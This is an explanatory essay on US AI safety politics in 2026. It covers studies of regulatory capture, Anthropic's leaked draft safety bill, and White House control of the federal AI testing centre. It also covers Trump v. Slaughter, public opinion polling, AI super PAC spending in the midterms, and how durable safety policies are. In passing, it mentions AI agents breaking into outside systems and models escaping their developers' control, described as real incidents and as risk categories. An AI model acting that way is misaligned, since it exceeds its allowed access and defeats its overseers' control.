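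*Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, a more recent study by Birhane, Angius and colleagues, is much less cautious. It identifies 249 instances of capture mechanisms and calls on policymakers to treat the problem as an emergency, according to an abstract on the website of the Social Science Research Council. One of its two most common categories is "elusion of law", which covers violations and contentious interpretations of antitrust, privacy, copyright and labour law, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight*. A company that breaks copyright law has not necessarily steered a regulator, so many of these instances might not meet Carpenter and Moss's standard.

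### What companies put on the record

US federal agencies normally invite written comments from the public when they propose rules or ask for information. The legal scholar Wendy Wagner has argued that well-resourced companies can gain an advantage by submitting large amounts of technical material, which she calls information capture. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of this in comments on 40 AI-related proposals and requests for information from ten agencies. They collected 13,698 comments, removed short ones and mass-campaign duplicates, and used language models to extract the sources cited in the remaining 2,664.

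Businesses cited fewer sources than any other group except individuals. A business comment of typical length cited about four sources, while a university or civil society comment of the same length cited more than nine. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate of businesses. Trade associations, which often represent those businesses, cited legal sources at more than three times the rate of businesses.

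Commenters of all kinds often cited their own work. About 56% did so at least once, but 38 of the 779 accounted for 55% of all self-citations. Those 38 were 13 civil society organisations, ten businesses, nine universities and six trade associations. If self-citation is a means of information capture, its main users are a few very active organisations, most of which aren't companies.

The results count against the idea that AI companies overwhelm officials with technical evidence in public comments, but they don't show that companies lack an information advantage. Comments can't show what a company withheld, and a firm that can meet officials privately has less need to persuade them in writing. Tran and colleagues also did not examine what each citation was for or whether it affected a rule. Even an agency's reply to a comment is a poor sign of influence. The paper cites Alexander Love's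 study of 854 federal rules, in which about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text.

### The bill Anthropic circulated

In autumn 2026 Anthropic gave a few congressional offices a confidential draft of a federal AI safety bill. Outsiders could examine the draft this early only because someone leaked it, and Politico published it on 16 October. A European expert whom Wei and colleagues interviewed had said that the stage before a proposal exists may matter most, because it determines what the law looks like.

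Anthropic's leaked draft bill would have let the Commerce Department ask a federal court to block a model's release or use. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, the department would have had to show a foreseeable and imminent risk that a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control would cause more than $1 billion in damage, or kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. No other agency or official could have suspended a model.

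Under the draft, independent evaluators would have checked developers' models and reported any imminent risk to the department within 72 hours. Developers could have paid the evaluators, as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. The draft would also have overridden state laws on public disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, but not child safety or civil rights laws.

*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) compares Anthropic's draft bill with the FRONTIER Act, the main bill then before Congress, and finds the draft weaker in two main ways. Evaluators would certify themselves, and the department could never set standards for them. Charlie Bullock of LawAI predicted that evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least demanding audits. The draft would also make it very hard to block a model. The court would decide every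 question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators, and would have to weigh the harm a blocking order might do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, objected that the draft did not tell the court to weigh the harm of leaving the model available.

The "without deference" clause goes further than *Loper Bright*, which left agencies wide latitude on technical facts. Under the draft, a judge with no background in AI would have decided those facts from scratch.

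Hashim credited the draft with better provisions than FRONTIER on company security, containment failures and automated AI research. Anthropic wanted to override state laws, but FRONTIER would also have done so at the time. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) had argued in July that the discussion draft behind FRONTIER was the best federal framework yet proposed, but harmful on balance because it overrode so much state law.

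Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied publicly within days. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces much of the reply.

- On state laws, Cimino conceded that the wording was "not precise enough". Anthropic would rewrite it to make clearer that states could set standards for evaluators and regulate a developer's ability to shut a model down.
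- On blocking, he said that the power to halt a model is substantial and that the law should guard against its abuse. He compared the procedure with the way courts handle urgent workplace dangers, and accepted that the bar must not be so high that the government never uses the power.
- On the damage thresholds, he said that Anthropic had copied them from Californian law and that it was probably time to reconsider them.

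Mowshowitz answered that mistakes with frontier AI may be irreversible, so the government should be able to withdraw a model first and argue in court afterwards. He also noted that in a workplace emergency, a judge can issue a temporary order without notifying the employer. Cimino's comparison therefore supports a quick procedure more than a demanding one.

By Carpenter and Moss's standard, the draft is an attempt at influence but not yet capture, because Congress hasn't enacted it. Anthropic's motive is also debatable. After its dispute with the Pentagon, the company had good reason to fear that a president might use a safety law to punish a critic. Court review would protect every developer from such punishment, and the public also has an interest in that review.

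But protection from abuse doesn't require everything in the draft. A company worried only about a vindictive president could have proposed that emergency orders expire unless a judge confirms them within days. It wouldn't have needed to bar the Commerce Department from ever setting standards for evaluators, a ban that mainly makes audits easier for the companies that pay for them.

### The charge that safety rules are themselves capture

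Stigler's theory also suggests that safety rules can favour the largest companies. If complying with a law costs $5 million a year, OpenAI would pay about 0.01% of its annualised revenue, while a company with $50 million in revenue would pay 10%. Thomas Metcalf's *AI Safety and Regulatory Capture* (2025) argues that AI safety is at greater risk of capture than earlier writers acknowledged. Dickinson argues from history that hurried laws on new technologies tend to entrench established firms, and would rely mainly on general laws against fraud and injury.

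Most frontier safety laws so far spare small companies by applying only to models trained with huge amounts of computing power. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, points out that a fixed threshold will cover more and more models as training becomes cheaper, including those of small firms that can't afford to comply. He would regulate the largest developers as companies, regardless of the size of each model. This would also cover the internal prototypes that current law tends to miss, so critics of overregulation and advocates of stricter rules could both support it.

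Ball also worries that professions and industries threatened by AI could capture a central regulator and use it to hold the technology back. He would rely instead on competing private regulators that the government authorises.

In *Anti-Regulatory AI* (2025), Rui-Jie Yew and Brian Judge argue that companies can use safety evaluations and benchmarks to draw regulators away from independent oversight and towards voluntary standards that the industry controls. In their view, the danger is too little regulation, which safety work helps to cause.

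These claims predict different things, so evidence could help to separate them.

| Evidence | If safety rules shield large firms | If large firms weaken safety rules |
|---|---|---|
| Private lobbying | They ask for licences and lower thresholds | They ask for exemptions and smaller fines |
| News of a stricter rule | Investors value them more highly relative to small rivals | Investors value them less |
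| New competitors | Fewer companies enter where the rules are strict | Entry depends mainly on the cost of training |
| Accidents | Strict rules bring little improvement | Weakened rules leave avoidable accidents |

To test Yew and Judge's claim further, researchers need to check whether privacy and consumer regulators bring fewer cases against companies that adopt voluntary safety standards. Anthropic's draft only partly fits their argument, because it would have displaced state rules on frontier safety but left other fields of law in place.

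Lobbying so far suggests that large firms weaken the rules. OpenAI opposed SB 53 before it passed, and Wei and colleagues note that many companies that support regulation in public are much less supportive in private. Only three of their interviews discussed using regulation against competitors, and one expert said that legal barriers hardly matter when a training run costs a billion dollars.

However, in May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, urged the US Senate to create an agency that would license powerful models. Another expert told Wei and colleagues that developers weren't seeking protection from competitors because their products weren't yet a commercial success. That reason no longer applies to OpenAI, given its present revenue. A law can also benefit large firms in two ways, by costing small rivals too much and by requiring too little of the largest firms it covers.

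### The White House and the US testing centre

Most of the concern about CAISI's independence is about the president, though some is about industry. In October The Information reported that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. According to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cited that report, they would answer to Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology policy director, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. About six months earlier, the commerce secretary had invited both men to help manage the centre. A White House official said that poor coordination with the Commerce Department had shown the need to bring the centre's leaders closer to decisions on AI.

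In November, ABC News reported that, according to two anonymous former government officials, the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that political appointees might alter or soften the centre's findings to please the technology industry. The centre had already stopped publishing its reports by August, when members of Congress began asking why. The October request therefore can't explain why publication stopped, though the earlier invitation to Kratsios and Cairncross might.

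A president may lawfully direct a unit of the Commerce Department, and it is reasonable for an elected leader to decide whether to hold back a model. But this arrangement does badly on the test for political control because it is informal, an unnamed official gave the reason for it, and the White House did not answer specific questions about the centre. There is no public evidence that anyone has changed a finding, but if someone did, outsiders would have no published report to compare with the government's decision.

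Some secrecy is justified, but UK AISI has published its main results on Claude Mythos and GPT-6 Astra. If CAISI did the same, a president could still ignore a bad result, but would have to do so in public.

Others argue that closeness to the president could give the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. More prominence is plausible. The centre can't block a model, so its findings matter only if someone powerful acts on them, and the delay of GPT-5.6 showed that a government request can be enough to postpone a release. But this influence lasts only while the president is interested, and he also listens to AI executives. As of November, the centre's budget had not grown.

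### What *Trump v. Slaughter* allows

For most of the past century, Congress could have answered these concerns by creating an independent commission whose members served fixed terms and could be dismissed by the president only for a cause such as neglect of duty. The Supreme Court upheld this limit on dismissal for the Federal Trade Commission in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935).

On 29 June 2026 the court overruled that decision by six votes to three in *Trump v. Slaughter*. President Trump had removed Rebecca Slaughter, a Democratic member of the FTC, without claiming any such cause. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, who must therefore be able to dismiss the officials who exercise it. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains that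 this power includes issuing binding rules for private parties, deciding cases within the agency and suing in federal court. An AI regulator that licensed developers or ordered them to withdraw models would almost certainly exercise executive power.

The court made an exception for the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. In *Trump v. Cook*, decided 5–4 the same day, it found that the Fed belongs to a class of bodies that do not exercise executive power, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026). The exception rests on the distinct history of monetary policy, so a new AI agency could hardly claim it.

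Slaughter argued that independence lets commissioners decide on the merits and protect the public, according to Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026). The majority replied that officials with power over private citizens should answer to someone voters elected. Independence from the president also doesn't guarantee independence from industry. The Interstate Commerce Commission, founded in 1887 to regulate railways, was the first modern independent agency. In a 1952 article, the political scientist Samuel Huntington argued that it had come to depend on the railways for political support and served their interests in return.

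Congress can still shape how an agency works. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could require a commission to have a minimum number of members present, or a supermajority vote, before it acts. On a commission with three members from the president's party and two from the other, requiring four votes would mean that the majority needed at least one vote from the minority.

These safeguards restrain a regulator that does too much, but they also make it easier to stop one from acting. If the president dismissed the two minority members and left their seats empty, the remaining three could not reach the required four votes. Even a full commission might take too long to agree on an emergency order. A president who wanted to protect AI companies could leave the safeguards in place and rely on them to prevent action.

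The court did not decide how far Congress can protect lower-ranking officials from dismissal. This matters for CAISSI because, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), a draft of the act would have written the centre into law under a director appointed by the commerce secretary. Congress could try to protect such a director, but the law firm Jones Day (2026) expects the ruling to encourage arguments that the president can remove lower-ranking officials too.

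A more promising approach would be for Congress to protect the information by requiring the centre to publish each evaluation by a fixed date and send any secret parts to congressional committees. Courts can order an agency to carry out a specific statutory duty, whoever runs the agency, but they can't make it test models well.

Congress could also place some testers in its own branch of government. The president can't dismiss the head of the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. But in *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986) the Supreme Court held that an official whom Congress can remove may not carry out the laws. Such a testing body could therefore tell Congress and the public that a model was dangerous, but someone who answers to the president would have to order the model withdrawn.

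## Public concern, party division and the will to regulate

A president who has the power to order a dangerous model withdrawn must also be willing to use it. Public opinion is a poor guide to this political will. Most polls measure preference, or what people favour when an interviewer raises the subject. Salience, or how much the issue affects their vote, is harder to measure. Politicians consider both, along with whether acting would lose them donations or allies, or start a quarrel with their party's leader.

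A popular policy can lose a candidate votes. In October 2026, 66% of Americans wanted more regulation of AI and 12% wanted less, according to Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Suppose 1% of those who want more regulation would switch their vote over the issue, compared with 10% of those who want less. The second rate could be higher because that group includes people whose jobs or investments depend on AI. A candidate who supports regulation would then gain 0.66% of the electorate and lose 1.2%, even though voters favour the policy by more than five to one. These switching rates are invented, but the real rates would matter more to a candidate than the 66% support.

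### What the polls found

AP-NORC, a research centre of the Associated Press and the University of Chicago, surveyed 2,140 adults in late September 2026, with a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% thought AI was developing too quickly in the United States, 8% too slowly, and a quarter at about the right pace. About eight in ten wanted the government to make it a priority to keep AI under human control.

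Polls found similar majorities in 2023. In July of that year, a YouGov poll for the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for regulation, found that 72% of voters wanted to slow AI development down and 8% wanted to speed it up. In Pew Research Center surveys, the share of people more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in August 2023, after ChatGPT appeared, and was still 50% in June 2025.

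Other measures kept rising. The share of Americans who told YouGov that AI would harm society rose from 34% in December 2024 to 47% in June 2025. Support for more regulation rose six points between December 2025 and October 2026 in polls by Navigator Research, a progressive-aligned pollster. If each poll reached about a thousand people, chance alone could produce a change of about four points, so opinion probably moved, but not by much.

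In spring 2025, Gallup asked 3,128 adults to choose between keeping rules on AI safety and data security, even if AI developed more slowly, and developing AI as fast as possible with fewer rules. The table compares the result with the two polls from autumn 2026.

| Pollster | Position | All | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup, 2025 | Keep the rules, even if AI develops more slowly | 80% | 88% | 79% |
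| AP-NORC, 2026 | AI is developing too quickly | 64% | 76% | 54% |
| Navigator Research, 2026 | More regulation | 66% | 74% | 61% |

Gallup's question didn't mention rival countries, and support weakens when a question does. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) describes a Politico poll in which 63% of respondents saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. Yet respondents were split on whether the United States should slow down to reduce that risk if the country might fall behind. Trump's voters were particularly keen to keep the lead.

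There is thinner evidence on how high AI ranks among voters' concerns. AI had been drawing only about 1% of answers when Gallup asked Americans to name the country's most important problem without giving them a list. In an NBC exit poll in November 2026, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. The two figures aren't comparable, because the exit poll mentioned the subject and let people name several factors. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #85*, note that more voters cited other issues, including corruption and the cost of living, and that it is unclear how much AI affected the results.

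On the same day, local voters went against data centres in 40 of the 41 measures that put AI infrastructure directly on the ballot. But people may oppose a data centre because of electricity bills, noise or lost farmland, and a building ban in an Ohio township doesn't change how OpenAI isolates its research agents. A legislator could respond to this opposition by restricting construction without addressing frontier safety.

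### Why a majority may not get a law

In 2013 about nine in ten Americans supported background checks for all gun buyers. A bill to extend the checks won 54 votes in the Senate that April but failed because it needed 60.

An AI bill has to get through committees, the Speaker who controls the House's timetable, 60 senators in most cases, and the president. Each of these is a veto point, a place in the lawmaking process where one person or body can stop a measure, so the bill's opponents have to win only once. In September 2026 Speaker Mike Johnson signalled that the House would not act on AI before a six-week recess (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). Only a petition signed by 218 members could have forced a vote against his wishes.

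Opponents also tend to have more reason to fight. *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), by the economist Mancur Olson, traced this to how much each member of a group has at stake, as Stigler later did. Suppose a safety law would cost five developers $1 billion in total and save the public $10 billion. Each developer would lose $200 million, enough to fund years of lobbying. Each of 260 million adults would gain about $38, which is hardly worth the trouble of writing to a senator.

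Such laws do sometimes pass. The political scientist James Q. Wilson called this "entrepreneurial politics", because it usually takes someone who can turn a scandal into public pressure. In 1965 Ralph Nader published a book on dangerous cars, and General Motors was then caught hiring detectives to investigate him. In 1966 Congress passed a national car safety law, with no votes against it in the Senate.

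A similar campaign began in September 2026, when current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI publicly warned that their companies' products could threaten human existence. Within a week, members of both parties had started new efforts to regulate AI or revived old ones, according to Solender. Unlike Nader's campaign, it had not produced a federal law by early December.

### Whether AI is becoming a partisan issue

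In mid-2025, Pew found that 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a Republican budget bill.

The 22-point gap in the AP-NORC poll suggests that the parties have since moved apart, though the question was about the pace of development rather than concern. A majority of Republicans still thought AI was moving too fast. In the same poll, 23% trusted the Democrats more to handle AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither. Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats*, also from September, found a significant advantage for the Democrats. Rasmussen surveyed voters rather than all adults, which may explain some of the difference.

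Experiments on other issues show how quickly party leaders could widen the gap. In *Party over Policy* (2003), Geoffrey Cohen gave students a generous or a strict welfare proposal and told some of them which party supported it. Those students mostly followed their party, even when the proposal went against their usual views. In *Does Party Trump Ideology?* (2019), Michael Barber and Jeremy Pope told Americans that Donald Trump held either a liberal or a conservative position on issues such as the minimum wage. Many Republicans moved towards whichever position was attributed to him. People know less about AI regulation than about welfare or wages, so they may rely on their party even more.

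So far the cues on AI have been mixed. On 14 September Trump called the idea that AI would take over the world a "HOAX". Two weeks later he signed the White House accord on safety controls. Meanwhile, Republican senator Josh Hawley was pressing for a vote on an AI evaluation bill he had written with the Democrat Richard Blumenthal. Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, a cross-party pair in the House, wanted to require a "kill switch" that a person could activate.

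Republicans can also defy the president on AI without losing office. The White House pressed Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, to drop an AI transparency bill. He refused, campaigned against AI money and won his June contest for a state senate seat, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026).

Some Democrats have resisted regulation. Governor Newsom vetoed California's first frontier safety bill, and Governor Hochul cut the fines in New York's. But the Democratic Party as a whole is moving towards opposing the industry. *A generative election* (Merchant, 2026) cites an analysis which found that Democratic candidates in more than 130 federal and governors' races ran advertisements against technology companies or data centres. Two of the three serious bills for a federal AI regulator now have only Democrats as their main sponsors. If Republican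 voters come to see regulation as a Democratic cause, supporting it will become politically riskier for Republican legislators.

### Comparisons with climate change and COVID-19

Climate change is the example usually cited as a warning about polarisation. In the late 1990s, about half of each party's supporters told Gallup that the effects of global warming had already begun. By 2008, after party leaders had taken opposing positions, about three-quarters of Democrats and two-fifths of Republicans said so. The House narrowly passed a bill to limit emissions in 2009, but the Senate never voted on it. When Congress finally passed a large climate law in 2022, it relied mainly on subsidies, and no Republican voted for it.

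AI safety may be easier to legislate than climate policy. A limit on emissions raises the price of fuel that nearly everyone buys, and threatens jobs in many states. The direct costs of a frontier safety law fall on a few companies, some of which say they support such a law. But climate scientists could show legislators decades of temperature records, and AI researchers have nothing comparable for the risk of losing control of a model.

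COVID-19 shows how quickly public attention to a risk can change. On 25 March 2020, two weeks after the World Health Organization declared a pandemic, the US Senate voted 96–0 for a relief package of about $2 trillion. Agreement on the danger didn't last, and by July Pew found that 85% of Democrats but only 46% of Republicans considered the virus a major threat to the nation's health.

The relief package is a poor model for AI regulation because it gave money to households and companies, whereas a safety law mainly imposes restrictions. People could also see the pandemic in their own hospitals and workplaces, while most of the evidence on the Hugging Face break-in was in computer logs that only a few specialists could interpret. However, AI regulation would give voters less to resent than pandemic rules did, because it would not close schools or keep people at home.

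### Campaign money in the 2026 midterms

AI developers were divided in 2026, although Olson's theory suggests that they would pool their money against regulation. Most of the money went through networks of super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates.

The largest industry network, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state laws (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave another $25 million. Its main rival, Public First, wants stronger safeguards. Anthropic gave $40 million to a related nonprofit. According to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), Anthropic stipulated that its money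 could not be used on elections, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million to the super PAC network.

Sataua (2026), in *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared*, puts AI super PACs' total spending at $79 million across 68 congressional seats. Gage (2026), in *The AI Factions*, uses a different tracker and counts $72.3 million. Of that, $44.4 million came from groups that favour stricter rules, more than the $27.9 million from their opponents on Leading the Future's side. Gage's count covers only federal races, but Leading the Future also funded a committee backing Byron Donalds for governor of Florida, according to Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026).

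| Group | Supporters or leaders | Results in November |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Andreessen, Horowitz and the Brockmans | Lost three competitive races, in South Carolina, Montana and North Carolina; won mostly in safe seats |
| Public First | Amodei and Anthropic researchers | Its Democrats won; its Republicans mostly lost |
| Guardrails Alliance | AI industry employees and teachers' unions | All five candidates it opposed lost |
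| Tomorrow Together | Democratic campaign veterans | All six candidates it opposed lost |

The most expensive contest came earlier, in June's Democratic primary for New York's 12th district. Leading the Future spent over $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a co-author of the RAISE Act, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. Leading the Future therefore defeated its target without getting an opponent of regulation, and it did not publicly celebrate the result.

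### Why a win rate doesn't prove influence

A group can get a high win rate by backing candidates who were going to win anyway. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) reports that Fairshake, the cryptocurrency super PAC that served as a model for Leading the Future, won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite and 10 of the 18 that were competitive. It won 91% of its races overall but 56% of the competitive ones, where choosing sides at random would have won nine on average.

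Leading the Future's record in competitive races depends on who classifies them. Gage writes that the network lost every competitive race it entered in November. But Sataua counts Florida's 25th district among the most competitive races, and there the network backed Jared Moskowitz, a Democrat who won by five points.

The perfect record of the two groups that specialised in opposing candidates is weaker evidence than it looks. Both opposed Senator Jon Husted of Ohio, so their eleven victories involved ten candidates. Nine were Republicans, in a year when Democrats gained more than 40 House seats, and Gage warns that the effect of the money is hard to separate from that swing. The swing can't explain the defeat of the tenth, Los Angeles Democrat Jimmy Gomez, but many other factors could.

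Public First's results also followed party lines. If its advertisements or its candidates' views on AI had decided these races, its Republicans should have done better. Advertisements paid for by AI groups often barely mention AI. For example, Leading the Future's Republican arm ran one for Chris Gober, who won a Texas primary. It called him a "MAGA warrior" and referred to AI only indirectly, through technology investment that would help to "defeat China" (The Texas Tribune, 2026). His victory is therefore almost no evidence of what Texans think of AI regulation.

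Joshua Kalla and David Broockman's *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2018) combined 49 field experiments. Their best estimate of the average effect of campaign contact and advertising on whom people voted for was zero. They found effects in primaries, where voters can't rely on party labels, which may help explain why AI groups spent so much in primaries. By late October, only 5% of the groups' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races, according to Sledge. Observers also attributed this to the industry's unpopularity.

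Money can affect laws without changing an election result. A legislator who expects an $8 million campaign against her may drop a bill, and a count of wins and losses won't show it. Leading the Future finished with more than $20 million unspent and says it will be active in 2028. Its losses may make that threat less frightening, but a legislator in a close primary can't be sure it would lose again.

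### What the new Congress can do

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, which gives them control of committees, investigations and the legislative timetable (Franzen, 2026, *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means*). Republicans will no longer decide which AI bills reach a vote. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53 and the bill that Newsom vetoed, won a House seat in San Francisco.

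President Trump, however, can veto bills until January 2029. In *Pivotal Politics* (1998), the political scientist Keith Krehbiel argued that the legislators who matter most are those whose votes would end a Senate filibuster or override a veto. The table applies his idea to the new Congress. It uses NBC's projection of at least 258 Democratic House seats, quoted in Friedman's *What the shockingly large Democratic election sweep means for the tech world* (2026). It assumes that Democrats hold 54 Senate seats after gaining seven, that every Democrat votes in favour, and that nobody is absent.

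| Task | Votes needed | Democrats | Republicans needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass a bill in the House | 218 | 258 | 0 |
| End debate in the Senate | 60 | 54 | 6 |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 | 258 | 32 |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 54 | 13 |

Finding six Republican senators seems possible, given Hawley's support for a compulsory evaluation programme. Finding 13 who would vote to override the president's veto is much harder, and Congress has overridden fewer than one in ten vetoes in its history. The threat of a veto also weakens bills before they reach the president, because sponsors draft them around what he will sign. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) welcomes that pressure as a way to get a light-touch law.

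Democrats could attach AI rules to a bill that the president needs, such as the annual defence bill. In December 2020 Trump vetoed that bill, partly because it didn't repeal a law protecting internet companies from lawsuits, and Congress overrode him within days. Members of both parties were unwilling to lose the bill. The same reluctance could help AI rules become law, but only if enough Republicans first agreed to include them.

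A House committee can investigate AI companies without the president's signature. It can demand OpenAI's records and question the company's executives under oath, and it could ask why CAISSI stopped publishing its evaluations. Lieu had privately proposed a bipartisan select committee on AI if Democrats won the House. Such a committee could uncover and publicize dangers that developers have no legal duty to report, though it couldn't withdraw a model.

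### Whether political will is the bottleneck

Some AI safety advocates argue that the main obstacle is now a lack of political will rather than a lack of research. They point to uncontroversial measures that governments still haven't adopted. Biosecurity experts have long asked for a law requiring companies that make synthetic DNA to screen orders for dangerous sequences. The Trump administration's AI plan supported screening in 2025, but a year later screening was still not compulsory for all US suppliers.

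The cuts to the maximum fines in California's and New York's laws also support the argument, because keeping the original figures would have required no further research. Jason Green-Lowe, who ran the advocacy group Center for AI Policy, estimated in 2025 that American AI governance organisations employed about 3.6 researchers for every advocate. He had an interest in showing a shortage of advocates, but the imbalance is large enough to suggest that another advocate might achieve more than another researcher.

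The best reply is that politicians need a specific proposal to support, and nobody has worked one out for the hardest problems. Given the limits of current techniques that UK AISI's directors described, even a government ready to demand proof of safety could not yet say what that proof should contain. Missing analysis can also hold up simpler measures, as when Jay Obernolte dropped his proposal for a larger CAISI budget.

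Research can also create political will. Hawley and Blumenthal based their demand for a vote on incidents in which AI agents had broken into outside systems. They could cite those incidents because investigators had traced the attacks and explained them in public. Advocates reply that someone has to interpret the evidence, and that few officials will recognise a warning unless someone has prepared them for it. That is a good argument for advocacy, but it implies that advocacy complements research rather than competing with it.

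One way to test whether a lack of political will is holding a measure back is to imagine that a large majority of legislators became convinced tomorrow that it was needed. Congress could quickly pass a broader duty to report incidents, because LawAI has already drafted one. It could not quickly require a reliable test of whether a system more capable than its makers is safe. Political will is not yet the bottleneck for such a test, because developing it could take years of research. A legislature that becomes willing only after an accident will have to rely on whatever methods exist by then.

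## Whether safety policy survives a change of government

A safety policy is durable if it keeps working after the people who made it have left office. Opponents can formally repeal it, which leaves a public record of who did it and when. A policy can also weaken while its text stays in force. Legislators may cut a regulator's budget or postpone the date a duty begins, and a president may leave the regulator's top post empty, give the regulator a new mission or tell officials not to enforce the law.

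Even a popular law can fail if the government does not enforce it. In 2024 large majorities of both parties in Congress voted to ban the video app TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold it, and the Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law in January 2025. Congress never repealed any part of it, but President Trump told the Justice Department on his first day in office not to enforce it, and he kept extending that instruction until a sale closed a year later.

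### How easily each instrument comes undone

The table runs from the easiest American instrument to undo to the hardest.

| Instrument | Who can undo it | What stands in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary agreement | Any party to it | Embarrassment |
| Executive order | The president | A signature |
| Treaty | In practice, the president | A notice period, often six months or a year |
| Agency rule | The agency that made it | Public comment, written reasons and review by a court |
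| Statute | Both chambers of Congress and the president | The same veto points that made it hard to pass |

Treaties are less durable than many people expect. Two-thirds of the Senate must approve a treaty, but presidents have withdrawn from treaties without asking the Senate. In 2020, Trump gave notice that the United States would leave the Open Skies Treaty, which allowed unarmed surveillance flights, and the country left six months later.

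Agency rules last longer because an agency has to justify a reversal. In 1983 the Supreme Court unanimously stopped the Reagan administration from scrapping a rule on airbags and automatic seat belts because the administration had not given adequate reasons. Rules from the last months of a presidency are easier to undo because Congress can cancel recent rules by simple majority, as it did with more than a dozen in 2017.

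A safety institution can survive a change of government without a statute behind it, as UK AISI did. Rishi Sunak's Conservative government founded it in 2023, and the Labour government elected the following year kept it and expanded its work. Henry de Zoete, who advised Sunak on AI, is now one of its directors.

### From Biden's order to Trump's

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets presidents direct industry for national defence. Companies training a model with more than 10²⁶ operations had to tell the government and share the results of their safety tests. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have made the reports quarterly, but it had not finished the rule when Trump took office. Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, within hours of his inauguration.

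The AI Safety Institute survived the revocation, although the administration left it out of an AI summit in Paris that February. In late May, Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) reported that a draft announcement left the institute's responsibilities largely unchanged. Five days later the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, instead announced the name Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which dropped the word "safety". Lutnick complained that "censorship and regulations" had been used "under the guise of national security", according to MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept Ditches Safety in AISI Rebrand*.

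The centre continued to test models, but its new duties included opposing "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments" and helping to ensure American dominance of international AI standards, according to ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. That September it published an evaluation that found models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek less capable and less secure than American ones.

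MacKenzie's post for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, presented the change as a new name for the same core mission, while Stanciuc called it more than cosmetic. The testing supports MacKenzie's reading, and the new tasks support Stanciuc's.

By 12 October 2026 Reuters was using the centre's third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI. The centre's stated purpose hardly changed this time. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes it as "industry's primary point of contact" in government for testing and joint research, as the Commerce Department did in 2025. The more serious change was the end of published evaluations, which had already happened under the second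 name. The centre's budget, vacancies and publications are therefore better indicators of decay than its name.

Pre-release review returned under a government that had opposed it. After Anthropic restricted its Mythos model in April 2026, the centre signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. CSIS notes that these added to agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI from the Biden years. EO 14409 introduced a voluntary review in June.

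This history gives some support to the idea that the function survives the administration that created it. Any president will want to know whether a new model can break into American networks, and officials could act on this sooner because the centre still existed and already had a relationship with two of the main developers. The companies' agreements, legally the weakest instrument, outlasted Biden's executive order. They were useful to both sides, and neither had a reason to leave.

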